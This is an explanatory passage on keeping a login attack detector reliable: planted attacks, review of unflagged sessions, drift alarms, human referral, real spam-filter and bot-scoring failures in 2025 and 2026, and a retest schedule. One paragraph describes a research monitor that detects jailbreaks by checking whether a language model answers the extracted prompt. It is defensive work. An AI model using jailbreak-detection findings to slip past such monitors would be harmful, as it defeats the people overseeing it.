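Between retests, the company needs signs that the detector is getting worse. Labels arrive too late to be the only sign. Suppose the detector catches 2,700 of 3,000 attacks in a month, and analysts confirm those the same day. Of the 300 it missed, employees have reported only 60 by the end of the month. Recall then appears to be 2,700 / 2,760, or 98%, when it is actually 90%. Malware researchers face longer delays. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

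Planted attacks give faster results because the company already knows their labels. If testers stage two gateway attacks a day and recall there has dropped to 70%, the chance that the detector catches all 14 in a week is less than 1% (0.7^14), provided the attacks are independent. Engineers should keep planted attacks out of the training data, or the detector may learn to recognise the testers. Planted attacks can't show whether the detector would catch methods that the testers don't know.

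Reviewing unflagged sessions can reveal unknown methods, but it takes a lot of time. Under the specification, the detector raises about 190 alarms a day, which leaves the analysts time for 50 other sessions. It misses about ten attacks among a million sessions. If the analysts chose 50 unflagged sessions at random each day, they would find a missed attack about once every five and a half years. If they instead reviewed 25 unflagged gateway sessions a day, and the detector had stopped catching the one daily attack there, they would find a missed attack about every eight days. They could still fail to recognise it, and would learn nothing about states they didn't sample.

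An alarm that goes off when inputs look unfamiliar requires no labels. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests three ways of detecting drift, including a statistical comparison of old and new data, and retrains only when one of them signals a change. Like an anomaly detector, such an alarm would go off after harmless changes, such as new laptops for thousands of employees, and miss an attacker who imitates ordinary logins. It could also easily miss a change at the little-used gateway.

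Another option is to check what an attack does. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with other harmful questions and checks whether a language model answers them. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector missed. The monitor can find only jailbreaks that work on the language model it uses.

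The detector can also refer uncertain cases to a person. When Pendlebury and colleagues added this option to Drebin, its AUT rose from 0.577 to 0.717, but it referred 10,283 apps over two years. Labelling only 709 apps for retraining had achieved nearly the same AUT. MamaDroid referred 3,595 apps, and its AUT fell from 0.317 to 0.280. Referral also can't help with an attack that the detector classifies as benign with high confidence.

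### Failures of deployed detectors in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, had two similar failures in spring 2025. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that from 22 to 24 April, a learned model marked legitimate emails as spam, particularly those with links to Adobe. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that the service began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam on 25 April, and that Microsoft fixed this in early May. In a statement quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*, Microsoft said this happened because the emails resembled messages used in spam attacks. It gave the same explanation for the Adobe emails.

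A reply in the Microsoft user forum thread *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* says Microsoft reverted a change to fix the problem. If so, a faulty update is a more likely cause than gradual drift.

Changes to rules can do the same damage. Exchange Online quarantined legitimate emails as phishing from 5 to 12 February 2026, and the incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), lists an updated URL rule as the preliminary cause. In another case, an update to spam rules made Microsoft's servers reject legitimate mail to Outlook.com addresses. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* notes that recipients couldn't find these messages even in their spam folders.

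The cause of a detector's error isn't always public. In September 2026, Microsoft's Defender for Office 365 blocked legitimate Google links. BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft blamed an "inaccurate security classification", which could have come from a rule or a learned model.

A detector can also fail because of the software around it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions duplicated rows in the file that lists the model's features, making it too large for Cloudflare's servers to load. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, newer servers returned errors, while older ones gave requests a bot score of zero, which caused false positives for customers whose rules used the score. Cloudflare's systems now fall back on the last working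 configuration where possible.

All these incidents involved false positives or outages, which users notice quickly. Missed attacks are much less likely to become public, so the list is weak evidence of how often they occur.

### A retest schedule for the login detector

The company should keep the last version of the detector that passed every test, so that it can restore that version within minutes. It should also save every confirmed attack, including those that no longer occur, to compare versions.

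| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| Every day | Count sessions and alarms in each state, stage two gateway attacks, and review 50 unflagged sessions |
| Every month | Compare live sessions with the training data, and run a dated test on the latest month whose labels are at least 90 days old |
| New version or threshold | Repeat the full test for every state in the specification, and count the attacks lost and gained since the old version |
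| New training data | Check for near-duplicates and for sources that predict the label, then repeat the leave-one-source-out test |
| New office, device type or login method | Update the list of states, and stage attacks in the new ones before employees start using them |
| New attack method in the incident records | Stage it in every state that an attacker could reach |
| Changed rule | Run attacks that should match it, and count again how many attacks both the rule and the detector miss |
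| Changed log format or feature software | Run the same day's sessions through the old and new software, and compare the features and scores |
| Sudden change in the number of alarms | Check for software faults and harmless changes first, then repeat the staged attacks in the affected states |
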